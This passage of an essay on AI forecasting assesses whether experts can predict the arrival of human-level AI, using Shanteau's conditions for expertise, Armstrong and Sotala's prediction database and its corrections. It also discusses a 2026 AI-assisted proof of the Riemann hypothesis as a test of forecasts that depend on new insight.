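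Kott and Perconti (2018) reported much better results over a long period in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*. They assessed predictions from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, from guns and missiles to unmanned systems, and rated the overall accuracy as quite high. Muehlhauser knew of this study when he wrote his review, and he thought it shared many of the weaknesses of the others. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every technology forecast for 25 years ahead is hopeless.

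Energy costs allow a cleaner comparison, because there are both expert and formula-based forecasts of the same costs. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. The formula-based forecasts used either Wright's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles, or a general form of Moore's law, under which it falls by a constant percentage each year.

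The formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their middle estimates were closer for five of the six technologies. For costs in 2030, which nobody can check yet, the experts again tended to give narrower ranges than the formulas. This supports Armstrong's claim that experts are overconfident, at least for these experts.

But the experts and the formulas mostly erred in the same direction. For five of the six technologies, the middle forecasts of both were too high, because costs fell faster than either past data or expert opinion had suggested. For wind power, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* compares a survey from 2015 with one from 2020. Costs fell so quickly between the two that the 2020 experts expected wind power in 2050 to cost half what the 2015 experts had predicted. The energy experts were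 too pessimistic about progress, which is the opposite of what people who distrust experts' dates often assume.

Meng and colleagues looked at forecasts no more than ten years old, for a few technologies with related costs. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement from CMCC, a climate research centre involved in the work, they warn against concluding that formulas generally beat experts. For a technology nobody has built yet, expert opinion is often the only evidence available.

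### Can colleagues tell who is accurate?

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether the professional recognition that Shanteau used to define experts is associated with accuracy. In six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, 123 people from medicine, ecology and other life sciences briefly introduced themselves, then privately rated how well each person, including themselves, would answer questions about the workshop's subject. They then answered five to ten factual questions whose answers the organisers knew.

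The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. The correlation between participants' ratings of their own expertise and their colleagues' ratings of it was 0.85 overall, even though some had known each other for only about a minute. They based their ratings mostly on years of experience. But none of the correlations between reputation and accuracy was statistically significant, before or after the participants discussed their answers.

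Reputation may still be of some use in identifying accurate people. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, too few to detect a modest relationship reliably, and after discussion the better-regarded people were at least slightly more accurate in five of the six. The questions were also about facts rather than the future. The benefit of discussion was clearer, since people's answers generally improved after they saw and discussed each other's estimates.

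### Problems with the list itself

Shanteau had ten conditions and a couple of dozen professions to fit them to, so he was likely to find some pattern. The best reply to this objection is that others have reached similar conclusions from other evidence. Kahneman and Klein were trying to settle an argument about intuition and concluded that predictability and feedback matter. Stewart and colleagues could predict differences between temperature and precipitation forecasts from differences between the two tasks. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, reviewed why some professions perform worse than others and attributed it to outcomes that are hard to measure, poor feedback and a lack of accurate tools or decision aids.

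The list also has no weights for its conditions and no pass mark. The success of weather forecasters suggests that good feedback and good data can make up for a changing subject, but without weights we can't work out how much of each is needed. This matters less when nearly all the conditions support the same conclusion, because the choice of weights then makes little difference.

Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010) argue in *Expertise of Court Judges* that general characteristics are a poor way to assess experts, and that researchers should look at the specific tasks an expert has to do. They would probably object to adding up a profession's marks. Focusing on tasks makes the conditions more believable but harder to use, since someone has to describe each task carefully before applying them.

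Overlap between the conditions is a more serious problem for anyone who counts them. If an event can happen only once, and not for decades, then predicting it is a unique task, with no feedback from earlier attempts and no record of similar cases from which to build a decision aid. The task fails three conditions for the same reason, so "it fails nine out of ten" sounds much worse than it is. Defenders can merge the conditions into two or three broader ones, as Kahneman and Klein did, and lose little except the high count of failures.

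Two of the conditions are nearly circular. If we call a problem unpredictable because experts have failed to predict it, we can't then explain their failure by its unpredictability. Stewart and colleagues show how to avoid this for weather, where researchers can measure how closely the available information is linked to what happens, regardless of who makes the forecast. This measurement requires many past cases, so a claim about whether a single future event is predictable has to rest on a theory of what causes the event.

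Agreement has a similar problem. Accurate experts will mostly agree because they are all close to the truth, so agreement may be a result of competence and not a cause of it. Shanteau's wording avoids some of this problem because it leaves out the experts' conclusions, but Armstrong's broader version doesn't. Experts can also agree closely and still be wrong, as Burgman's participants were about who would do best.

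### Which conditions have the best support?

Predictability has the strongest support, since Stewart and colleagues tied it directly to accuracy. But experts don't always have an advantage over novices on predictable tasks. Burgman and colleagues cite evidence that experts outperform novices mainly on problems of moderate difficulty, and do no better on very simple or very complex ones.

Decision aids come next. Goldberg's formulas and the energy forecasts both support them, but the aids help only where there is past data with useful patterns in it. The same studies give some indirect support to objective analysis, because building or checking a formula requires measurements.

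The evidence that feedback matters comes from several fields but is harder to interpret. Mellers and colleagues point to meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers, who are all well calibrated in their own work and learn their results quickly. All three also repeat the same task many times, so it is hard to separate the effect of feedback from that of repetition. The proliferation specialists' results suggest that people who know enough about the causes can sometimes forecast well without feedback on forecasts that look equally far ahead.

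Decomposition has had mixed results, and the most encouraging ones come from energy. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for forecasting the cost of a new technology. Researchers ask experts about things they can observe, namely how complex the technology's parts are and how much each part must be adapted to the site. They then use data on older technologies to estimate how fast costs should fall, rather than asking the experts to predict costs, which experts do badly. When Sievert and colleagues tried this on solar and wind power in 2024, the projected cost ranges overlapped with the actual costs by 83% to 100%. But they already knew the actual costs, so the method still needs to be shown to work on a technology whose future costs are unknown.

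The remaining conditions have less support. The success of weather forecasting counts against the idea that experts need a subject that doesn't change. The distinction between things and behaviour fits Shanteau's professions well, though it can't explain why specialists could foresee which governments would build bombs but not which borders would move. None of these studies tested whether experts do better when people expect them to make some errors.

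## How does predicting AI's arrival measure up on each condition?

Armstrong and Sotala wrote that a "brief glance" at the ten conditions was enough to expect poor forecasts of AI's arrival. They did not work through the conditions one at a time, and they named only one as clearly favourable, the tolerance of errors. They also weren't sure that every condition applied, and asked whether a forecast about human-level AI is about a thing or about behaviour. A longer look at the task as it stood in 2012 mostly supports them, but several conditions that seem unfavourable at a glance are less clearly so.

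### Building, judging and dating

Shanteau's conditions describe tasks, and AI experts do several. Most build AI systems. They also judge what existing systems can do, for instance when they review each other's papers. Some also predict when AI will reach human level. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the conditions apply to a specific task as well as to a whole field, so each of these three tasks needs its own rating.

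People who build AI systems get quick feedback, plenty of repetition and an objective measure of success. In 2012, for example, a programmer who changed a speech recogniser could run it that day on recordings with known transcripts and count the errors. If the change had made it worse, they could undo it and try something else.

Judging an existing system is nearly as favourable, because anyone with access can test it, though people may still disagree about what the results mean. In 2011 IBM's program Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but its score did not settle how intelligent it was. When an audience member mentioned Watson after the 2012 talk, Armstrong said he had the impression that many earlier forecasters would have assumed such a machine must have general intelligence.

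Someone predicting when human-level AI will arrive has no such system to run or test. The table gives marks for all three tasks as of 2012. In the last column, the marks for errors, feedback, decomposition and "things or behaviour" follow what Armstrong and Sotala wrote. The other marks are a plausible reading of the conditions, and nobody has measured them.

| Condition | Building a system | Judging an existing system | Dating human-level AI |
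|---|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Good | Good | Leans poor |
| Things or behaviour | Good | Good | Unclear |
| Agreement on stimuli | Good | Mixed | Poor |
| Predictability | Mixed | Good | Depends on what AI requires |
| Expected errors | Good | Good | Good |
| Repetition | Good | Good | Poor |
| Feedback | Good | Good | Poor |
| Objective analysis | Good | Mixed | Poor |
| Decomposition | Good | Good | Mixed |
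| Decision aids | Good | Good | Poor |

A researcher can therefore be an expert at building and judging AI systems and have no particular skill at predicting when they will arrive. The founders of the field may be an example. In 1955 four scientists proposed that ten people spend the following summer at Dartmouth College working on artificial intelligence. They expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including how to make machines use language and improve themselves. One of the four, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed the first mass-produced general-purpose computer. Armstrong and colleagues think all four had probably learned first-hand what computers could and couldn't do, and consider the research plan sensible and well divided into parts. Every problem in it turned out to be much harder than the organisers thought.

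Armstrong and colleagues suspect that the organisers' success misled them. The organisers were used to solving complex problems by modelling them in simple terms, and intelligence looked like another such problem. Computers could already do calculations that only very capable people could manage, so the organisers had no reason to expect that understanding English, which almost anyone can do, would be harder. They were planning one summer's work rather than predicting when human-level AI would arrive, so people who build AI may be poor at predicting even its near future.

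The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, by contrast, knew little about AI research when he attacked it in 1965. But he argued that computers could not cope with ambiguity, which Armstrong considers true of the methods of the time. Dreyfus also predicted correctly that the optimism of the 1960s would fade. But according to Armstrong's talk, he more or less claimed that AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential, which was wrong. He had assumed that later systems would share the limits of the existing ones.

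### Where dating AI clearly fails

AI prediction fails most clearly on feedback, the condition to which Armstrong and Sotala gave the most weight. They wrote that most AI experts get no feedback on their predicted dates and have to rely on untested impressions. Someone who predicted 2100 has learned nothing yet, and even when a date passes, the forecaster learns little. Someone who predicted 2000 found out that year that the date was too early, but not whether the right answer was 2010 or 2150.

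Forecasters could get some practice by predicting earlier steps, such as when computers would recognise speech or translate well. When asked about this after the talk, Armstrong said surprisingly few experts had done it. He thought good predictions of this kind would count in a forecaster's favour, but not heavily, because they would still have to show that such abilities could be combined into a general intelligence.

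The task is also unique, since human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once. A forecaster could get around this by treating human-level AI as one new technology among many and studying how forecasts of the others turned out. An audience member suggested this, and Armstrong called it a very good idea, but he hadn't tried it because he had no convenient collection of predictions from other fields.

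Forecasters also had no objective way to check how close AI was. A soil judge can send a sample to a laboratory, but in 2012 no test could show whether the field was a tenth or nine-tenths of the way to human-level AI. In the talk, Armstrong ranked fields by how solid their predictions are and put AI forecasters last, below historians. Historians at least have past examples to study, but nobody had built a human-level AI.

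The forecasters were also predicting different things. Some of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected were about machines slightly below human level, and others were about superintelligence. One author predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, and a reader had to study the paper to work out what would count as one. Armstrong kept all these predictions together because he had too few to sort by definition. As a result, some of the fifty-year gaps between dates may come from people answering different questions. This makes the gaps weaker evidence that the forecasters were incompetent, though the gaps still make the predictions less useful to anyone who wants a date.

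Decision aids were rare, and the few that existed were hard to check. The economist Robin Hanson had built a model that predicts humanity's next revolution from the timing of earlier ones, including farming and industry. Armstrong and colleagues tested it by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. The industrial revolution might have begun in ancient Greece, or come later if Europe had had less coal, and either change would have altered the pattern the model relies on. Moore's law did better on the same test. They could find few changes that would have stopped it from holding as long as technological civilisation survived, except perhaps removing the free market. But Moore's law predicts computer hardware, so it can help predict when AI will arrive only if someone knows how AI depends on hardware.

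### Where the verdict is less clear

AI research partly meets the condition that an expert's subject be stable. It changes much more slowly than share prices, and published papers stay the same. But over several decades, researchers may replace the methods that today's experts understand best, in which case those experts' detailed knowledge would be of the wrong methods.

Armstrong and Sotala ask whether predicting AI's arrival is about things or behaviour, and the answer isn't obvious. An AI system is a thing, but its arrival date depends on what researchers, companies and governments choose to do. An audience member made this point to Armstrong, citing the space race and the Human Genome Project, where money mattered at least as much as technology. Armstrong replied that he had looked only at what other people predicted, and that AI research was held back by a lack of insight rather than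 a lack of desire to build AI. Someone making a forecast in 2012 couldn't know whether a government would decide in 2030 to fund a huge AI project, so this condition probably leans towards poor expert performance.

The lack of decomposition is due more to the forecasters than to the task. Armstrong and Sotala wrote that nothing stopped experts from breaking the problem into parts, and a few did, but a surprisingly large number relied on their feelings. Decomposition is one of the three conditions that Armstrong's talk singled out, and the one forecasters could most easily have improved. Doing so might not have helped them much, since the Dartmouth organisers broke their problem down well and still misjudged every part of it.

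Predicting AI's arrival clearly does well on only one condition, that errors are expected. This helps less than it seems to, because forecasters can't learn from mistakes they never discover, however tolerant others are. That tolerance may even have made AI forecasters careless. Armstrong said that some of them wrote things about AI that they would obviously never have written about any other subject.

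Five conditions count clearly against people who predict when human-level AI will arrive. Three of these (feedback, repetition and decision aids) fail largely because the event has never happened before. The result is still poor, and the five include the condition that Armstrong and Sotala thought most important. The remaining condition, predictability, cannot be judged without some idea of what it would take to build human-level AI.

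### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala approached predictability by distinguishing grind from insight. People can usually predict grind well. Predicted release dates for video games are often too optimistic but seldom ridiculous, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Project managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved in it. Their best example was Moore's law. Thousands of engineers work on making chips faster, so one team's failure and another's lucky break roughly cancel out, and overall progress follows a steady curve.

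A missing idea has no such average. Suppose it has a 2% chance of turning up in any given year. The chance that it is still missing after *n* years is 0.98ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 34 years. Even for a forecaster who knows these exact odds, the 80% range runs from about 5 years to about 114.

Forecasters of AI don't know the odds or even which ideas are missing. Armstrong and Sotala noted that prediction would be somewhat easier if several different insights could each lead to AI on their own, though a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming so. If AI needs a single idea that has a 2% chance of being found each year, the median forecast is 34 years. With five such ideas, the median drops to about 7 years if any one of them is enough and rises to about 100 if AI needs them all. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every idea on the list and still differ by about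 90 years because they disagree about how many of the ideas AI needs.

Forecasters who argue "Moore's law, hence AI" leave this difficulty out. In Armstrong's words, they solve "a much easier problem, but the wrong one". They predict when computers will match the brain's operations per second, which is only moderately uncertain. If two forecasters' estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 1,000, and computers double in power every two years, their dates will be about 20 years apart. The step from the hardware to a working mind could add nothing or a hundred years, and these forecasters assume, without saying so, that it adds nothing.

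The criticism is that forecasters who assumed grind would be enough gave readers no reason to think so. They might still have been right that AI doesn't need insight. Armstrong and colleagues likewise wrote that a forecast based on grind deserves more trust only if its author has made a good case that grind is enough. They added that the distinction between grind and insight is one of degree.

### The Riemann hypothesis

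Proving the Riemann hypothesis, Armstrong and Sotala's standard example of insight, has since become a test of it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, after several independently written programs had checked it.

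Hardly anyone had expected the proof so soon. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, was 2035 only days earlier. About a month before the proof, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050. The Metaculus estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He adds that many forecasters on the site don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

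Metaculus estimates of when the Riemann hypothesis will be resolved also differed by more than fifteen years between questions, even though the problem is clearly stated. A list of related questions beside *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021) gave April 2044, with a range from June 2030 to February 2075, based on 65 forecasters. A separate question about all the unsolved Millennium Prize problems gave December 2059, based on 21 forecasters.

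Armstrong and Sotala wrote in 2012 that the age of the Riemann hypothesis hinted that it probably wasn't about to be solved. One simple way to put a number on this is to assume that 2012 was equally likely to fall at any point between when the problem was posed and when it is solved. The chance that a problem open for *T* years will be solved in the next *t* years is then *t* / (*T* + *t*). Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859, so *T* was 153, and the chance of a proof within 14 years was 14/167, or about 8%. Their guess was reasonable, and events with an 8% chance do sometimes happen. But the rule ignores what mathematicians and computers are doing, so it would have given a similarly low chance in 2026, when AI was already solving other famous problems.

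Specialists who followed the mathematics closely had better information, but they still could not predict when the hypothesis would be settled. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a related result along the way. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis. Maynard was judging existing methods, and he may have been right about them. He did not rule out that someone would find another method within three months, and he could not have known whether they would from his expertise in the existing ones.

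According to Alpöge's timeline, the steps that led to the proof began with a result that the AI company OpenAI announced on 6 October and ended on 16 November. A forecaster in September could not have taken that result into account. This is what Armstrong and Sotala meant by insight, and they would have expected the forecasts to fail as they did. The forecasts also predicted too late a date for the proof, which fits Armstrong's warning that uncertainty should grow in both directions.

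But the work that produced the proof looks partly like grind. In the August attempt, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and handed the checking to 60 copies of itself. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) repeats the journalist Konstantin Kakaes's comparison of Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. If a company can get more new ideas by paying for more computing, then money can buy insight, at least in mathematics. The timing was still hard to predict. Everyone could see the spending and the earlier results, but the forecasts were still off by nine years in the final week.

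The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis also existed before anyone could fully explain it, though in 2012 it was natural to suppose that a problem needing insight would stay unsolved until somebody had the insight. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the Lean code himself and then began a readable account. By 22 November his draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

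Perhaps the Riemann hypothesis needed less insight than people thought. Häggström discusses a suggestion that a problem solved sooner than expected may have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, accepted this but replied that if the Riemann hypothesis was easier than it looked, finding much more efficient ways to build AI might be too. Häggström regards the suggestion mostly as a way to avoid an alarming conclusion. Either way, it is a problem for anyone who wants to sort tasks into grind and insight in advance, because mathematicians had studied the hypothesis for more than 160 years and could still be wrong about how hard it was.

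The Riemann hypothesis is only one case, chosen because it was famous, and a forecast with a wide range can miss once without being badly calibrated. But predicting when the hypothesis would be proved was in one respect easier than predicting when human-level AI will arrive. As Armstrong and Sotala noted, the hypothesis is clearly stated and only the proof was missing, whereas nobody could list the insights that AI would need.

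### P versus NP

Armstrong and Sotala's other example of insight is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists think the answer is no (P ≠ NP), but there is still no proof either way. In the Metaculus question about the Millennium Prize problems, forecasters had predicted a resolution in September 2072. According to Mowshowitz, real-money prediction markets raised the chance of a resolution before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% within about a week of the Riemann proof. He called this an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

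Specialists could disagree about the date of a proof without disagreeing about the mathematics. Suppose two of them believe that P ≠ NP and have followed the same AI results. One expects a proof soon because other famous problems have been solved so quickly, while the other expects none in their lifetime because they see no promising approach to this problem.

If neither specialist has a record of predicting when such proofs will arrive, an outsider cannot tell whose judgment to prefer. The specialists may also get little feedback. The first forecast cannot clearly fail because "soon" has no deadline, and the second specialist can never find out that they were right.

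## Did past predictions of AI bear the argument out?

If predicting when human-level AI will arrive is as unsuitable a task for experts as Armstrong and Sotala thought, past predictions should have been poor. In 2012 most of the predicted dates were still to come, so nobody could check this directly. They looked for indirect signs of poor forecasting, such as wide disagreement, dates that suited the forecaster, and expert predictions that resembled those of non-experts.

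They used a database of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had put together for the Singularity Institute by searching the literature. Many gave no date for human-level AI, since the database included philosophical arguments such as the claim that computers can't think because they don't have bodies. Armstrong could extract a date from 95 of the 257.

### From 95 statements to 95 dates

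Very few of the 95 named a year by which AI had a 50% chance of existing. Armstrong reduced each statement to a single year by following these rules:

- If the statement gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down.
- If it gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If it combined the opinions of several experts, he took the median expert's date.
- If it gave a date only for AI somewhat below human level, or far above it, he used that date unchanged. The two kinds were about equally common, and there were few of either.

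The rules still left some decisions to Armstrong. Someone who wrote "within thirty years" in 2000 might have meant a range centred on 2015 or a deadline of 2030. He read extracts from the papers to decide. In a blog post, *AI timeline predictions: are we getting better?* (2012), he admitted to "somewhat arbitrary choices and judgement calls". He and Sotala put the data online and encouraged readers to make their own estimates.

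*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace worked, removed duplicates, summaries of polls and repeat predictions that one person had made within ten years, and added a few predictions it knew of, which left 65. It then looked for up to two dates in each statement: the latest year by which the person implied that AI was still less likely than not to have arrived, and the earliest year by which they implied that it was more likely than not. For example, "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both dates, while "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050" gives only the first.

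Both methods can mislead. Armstrong's midpoint rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts would record "AI will obviously exist before 3000" as a prediction for the year 3000.

| How the statements were read | Median date | Mean date |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's rules, original 95 predictions | 2030 | 2040 |
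| Armstrong's rules, edited set | 2030 | 2046 |
| AI Impacts: latest year AI is still less likely than not | 2033 | 2067 |
| AI Impacts: earliest year AI is more likely than not | 2037 | 2067 |

The median changes by only seven years depending on who reads the statements, but the mean changes by 27 years because a few very distant dates affect it strongly.

### A wide spread and a favourite distance

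The predicted dates in Armstrong and colleagues' 2014 paper had a standard deviation, or typical distance from their average, of 26 years. This excludes dates beyond 2100. The 2012 version had seven such dates, and including them would have increased the standard deviation. Dates picked evenly at random from a ninety-year period, such as 2010 to 2100, would also have a standard deviation of 26 years.

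The spread of the predictions shows that the forecasters had not converged on an answer. Armstrong and colleagues went further and wrote that the predictions seemed little better than random guesses. The spread alone can't show that, because nobody can measure the predictions' accuracy without knowing the true date.

The predictions were more alike in how many years off they put AI. Of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala labelled "expert", 21 (34%) put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) labelled "non-expert". The mathematician I. J. Good repeatedly made predictions in this range, according to quotations that Muehlhauser collected in 2016. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he expected machines that could take over the hardest problems of science by 1978, 16 years later, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent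 machine" around 1994, 24 years later.

One explanation is that such dates are convenient. If AI is twenty years away, the forecaster's work matters now, but nobody can prove the forecast wrong until late in his or her career. Muehlhauser suggested a milder explanation, that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years because anything sooner seems implausible without a clear path to it, and anything later seems overconfident. By his rough reading of the data, the median forecast had moved about one year later with each passing year.

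But a date that keeps moving away can be reasonable. A forecaster who believes that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year has a median forecast of 20 years. If AI doesn't arrive in the next decade and the forecaster learns nothing new about the odds, the median will still be 20 years away, and their dates will look just like Good's.

The cluster is therefore weak evidence of bias. Armstrong wrote in his blog post that he skipped a formal statistical test because, with so little data, it would only give "a spurious feeling of certainty".

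### Did people predict AI just in time to save themselves?

Some also suspected that forecasters expect AI shortly before their own deaths, in time for it to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. According to Kelly, Pattie Maes of MIT had collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers. She reportedly found that each fell around the forecaster's seventieth birthday, but nobody kept the data.

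Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after each expected death, about ten would have fallen that close.

If people predicted that AI would arrive around the time of their own deaths, older forecasters would expect it much sooner than younger ones. In *The Maes-Garreau Law*, AI Impacts reports almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. It adds that the law might still hold for mind uploading, which could save a person from death more directly than human-level AI would.

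This result is mildly favourable to the forecasters. Armstrong and Sotala went looking for an embarrassing pattern and reported that it wasn't there.

### Why the failed predictions looked like the rest

Fifteen of the 95 predictions had failed by 2012. Most were made before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when interest in the field collapsed. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how many years away human-level AI was supposed to be in each failed prediction, and saw an "uncanny similarity" to the other predictions. They thought recent forecasters were probably making the same errors as their predecessors.

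AI Impacts argues in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that this doesn't follow. A prediction can fail only once its date has passed, so a collection of failed predictions contains too many short-range ones.

If thirty people had made predictions in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, with ten expecting AI in ten years, ten in twenty years and ten in thirty years, then by the end of 2010 all thirty of the ten-year predictions would have failed, but only twenty of the twenty-year ones and ten of the thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions would make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions. For the full set to have the same mix of timescales as the failures, people making predictions in 2010 would have to favour much shorter timescales than their predecessors did. A similar mix in both groups therefore suggests that old and new forecasters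 behaved differently, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

The better test compares old predictions with new ones directly, whether or not any have failed. AI Impacts split its edited set at the year 2000. For any given number of years ahead, the shares of older and newer forecasters who expected AI within that time differed by no more than about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Six predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic. All six expected AI sooner than the overall median of 30 years, which would have only a 1 in 64 chance of happening if each was equally likely to fall above or below the median.

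Different evidence still supports part of the original claim. Forecasters after 2000 expected roughly the same wait as those shortly before them, as if they had learned little in the intervening years. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so forecasters had little time to change their minds. An unchanged wait can also be reasonable, as the 3.4% example shows.

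### The misread column

The most damaging finding was that experts' predicted dates looked just like non-experts'. This suggested that years of working on AI did not help a person predict when human-level AI would arrive. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues repeated the claim, reporting standard deviations of 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'.

On 17 May 2016, Grace published her correction. She had used the database for other work, and she noticed that it had no column dividing people into experts and non-experts. Eight columns recorded how each person had arrived at their prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". The "expert authority" label was on 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts in the 2012 paper, and the remaining 33 matched the number of non-experts. Sotala suggested that someone must have misread the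 column.

As far as Grace could tell, "expert authority" covered both experts who gave a date from intuition without explaining it and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who backed a date with a model therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers counted as an expert. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was in the non-expert group, while Brad Darrach, who wrote about AI for *Life* magazine, was in the expert group. Five people were in both groups, including the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

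The labels were not random. Grace found only about ten entries that were obviously in the wrong group, though another thirty were doubtful for other reasons. She still thought the labels matched expertise too loosely for the result to be much evidence about experts. Armstrong and Sotala had really found that people who appealed to expert authority gave much the same dates as people who didn't. Grace thought this unsurprising, because whether someone mentions their reasons on a given occasion is fairly random. Kurzweil's date, for example, doesn't change much when he leaves out the argument from computer hardware.

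Grace didn't have time to sort all the forecasters into experts and non-experts and rerun the comparison. AI Impacts had divided them into four groups, which was the nearest substitute. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability, and "AI researchers" are everyone else in the field. Armstrong redid his analysis with these groups, and Grace published his figures with the correction. The median dates in the last column come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

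| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

AGI researchers were about four times as likely as the "others" to expect AI in 10 to 25 years, and the two groups' median dates are 68 years apart. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the medians since 2000 are based on 13 AGI researchers, 16 AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 others. He thought every group except the "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, so the correction did not remove the cluster.

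The new figures contradict the claim that experts and non-experts are indistinguishable. But they don't show that experts are any better, because experts' dates can differ from laypeople's without being more accurate. The original comparison would have been weak evidence even with correct labels. If laypeople get their dates from experts, the two groups will agree however much the experts know.

### What a 26-year spread implies

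The correction did not affect the overall spread, which includes everyone. The spread also lets us calculate something about accuracy without knowing when AI will arrive.

Suppose that all the predictions are about the same event, which has one true date. Take each prediction's error in years, square it, and average the squares. The result always splits into two parts:

average squared error = (standard deviation)² + (average prediction − true date)²

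The second part can't be negative, so the average squared error is at least 26², and its square root, the root-mean-square error, is at least 26 years. This error is exactly 26 years only if human-level AI arrives on the average of the predicted dates. If the average is 20 years off, the error rises to the square root of 26² + 20², or about 33 years. The predictions are too far apart to all be close to the arrival date, whenever it is.

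Anyone who plans around one prediction from the set should therefore be prepared for an error of decades. This is the best evidence in the database for Armstrong and Sotala's argument, and it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert.

Not all of the 26 years is error, though. The forecasters did not all mean the same thing by AI, so the correct date was not the same for all of them. Armstrong's midpoint rule also gave different dates to some people who agreed. Someone in 1960 had much less information than someone in 2010, so a person choosing among recent predictions might do better than the whole set suggests. Squaring the errors also gives large ones extra weight, so more than half of the forecasters could be off by less than 26 years.

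A wide spread of predictions doesn't show that the forecasters were overconfident, either. Whether they were depends on how wide a range each of them would have given, and most statements in the database don't include a range.

The spread also doesn't limit how accurate the average can be. The average's error appears only in the second part of the formula, and it could be zero or fifty years whatever the standard deviation. If some people guess too early and others too late, their errors partly cancel. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) concludes that many individual predictions must be wrong by decades, but that together they may still be quite informative. That depends on whether the errors fall on both sides of the truth, and there are reasons to think that the people in the database tended to err in the same direction.

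### Whose predictions are in the database?

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and traced many published predictions to their original sources. He then sorted AI Impacts' 65 predictions by who made them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Eighteen came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and talked on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat. Another 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three sources supplied 46 of the 65 predictions, or about 70%.

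Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, a historian, and Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind. The futurists were less varied and had discussed the subject with each other for years, so their eighteen dates contain much less information than eighteen independent opinions would. Muehlhauser also thought that the hardware extrapolations of Moravec and Kurzweil had probably influenced many later forecasters.

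The people who built the database worked for MIRI, which created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been active on the Extropy list. Muehlhauser suspected that searchers who moved in other circles, such as machine learning, would have found a rather different set of predictions. He came across several that were missing from the database. From 1971 to 1992, it had only three predictions, all based on trends in computing power.

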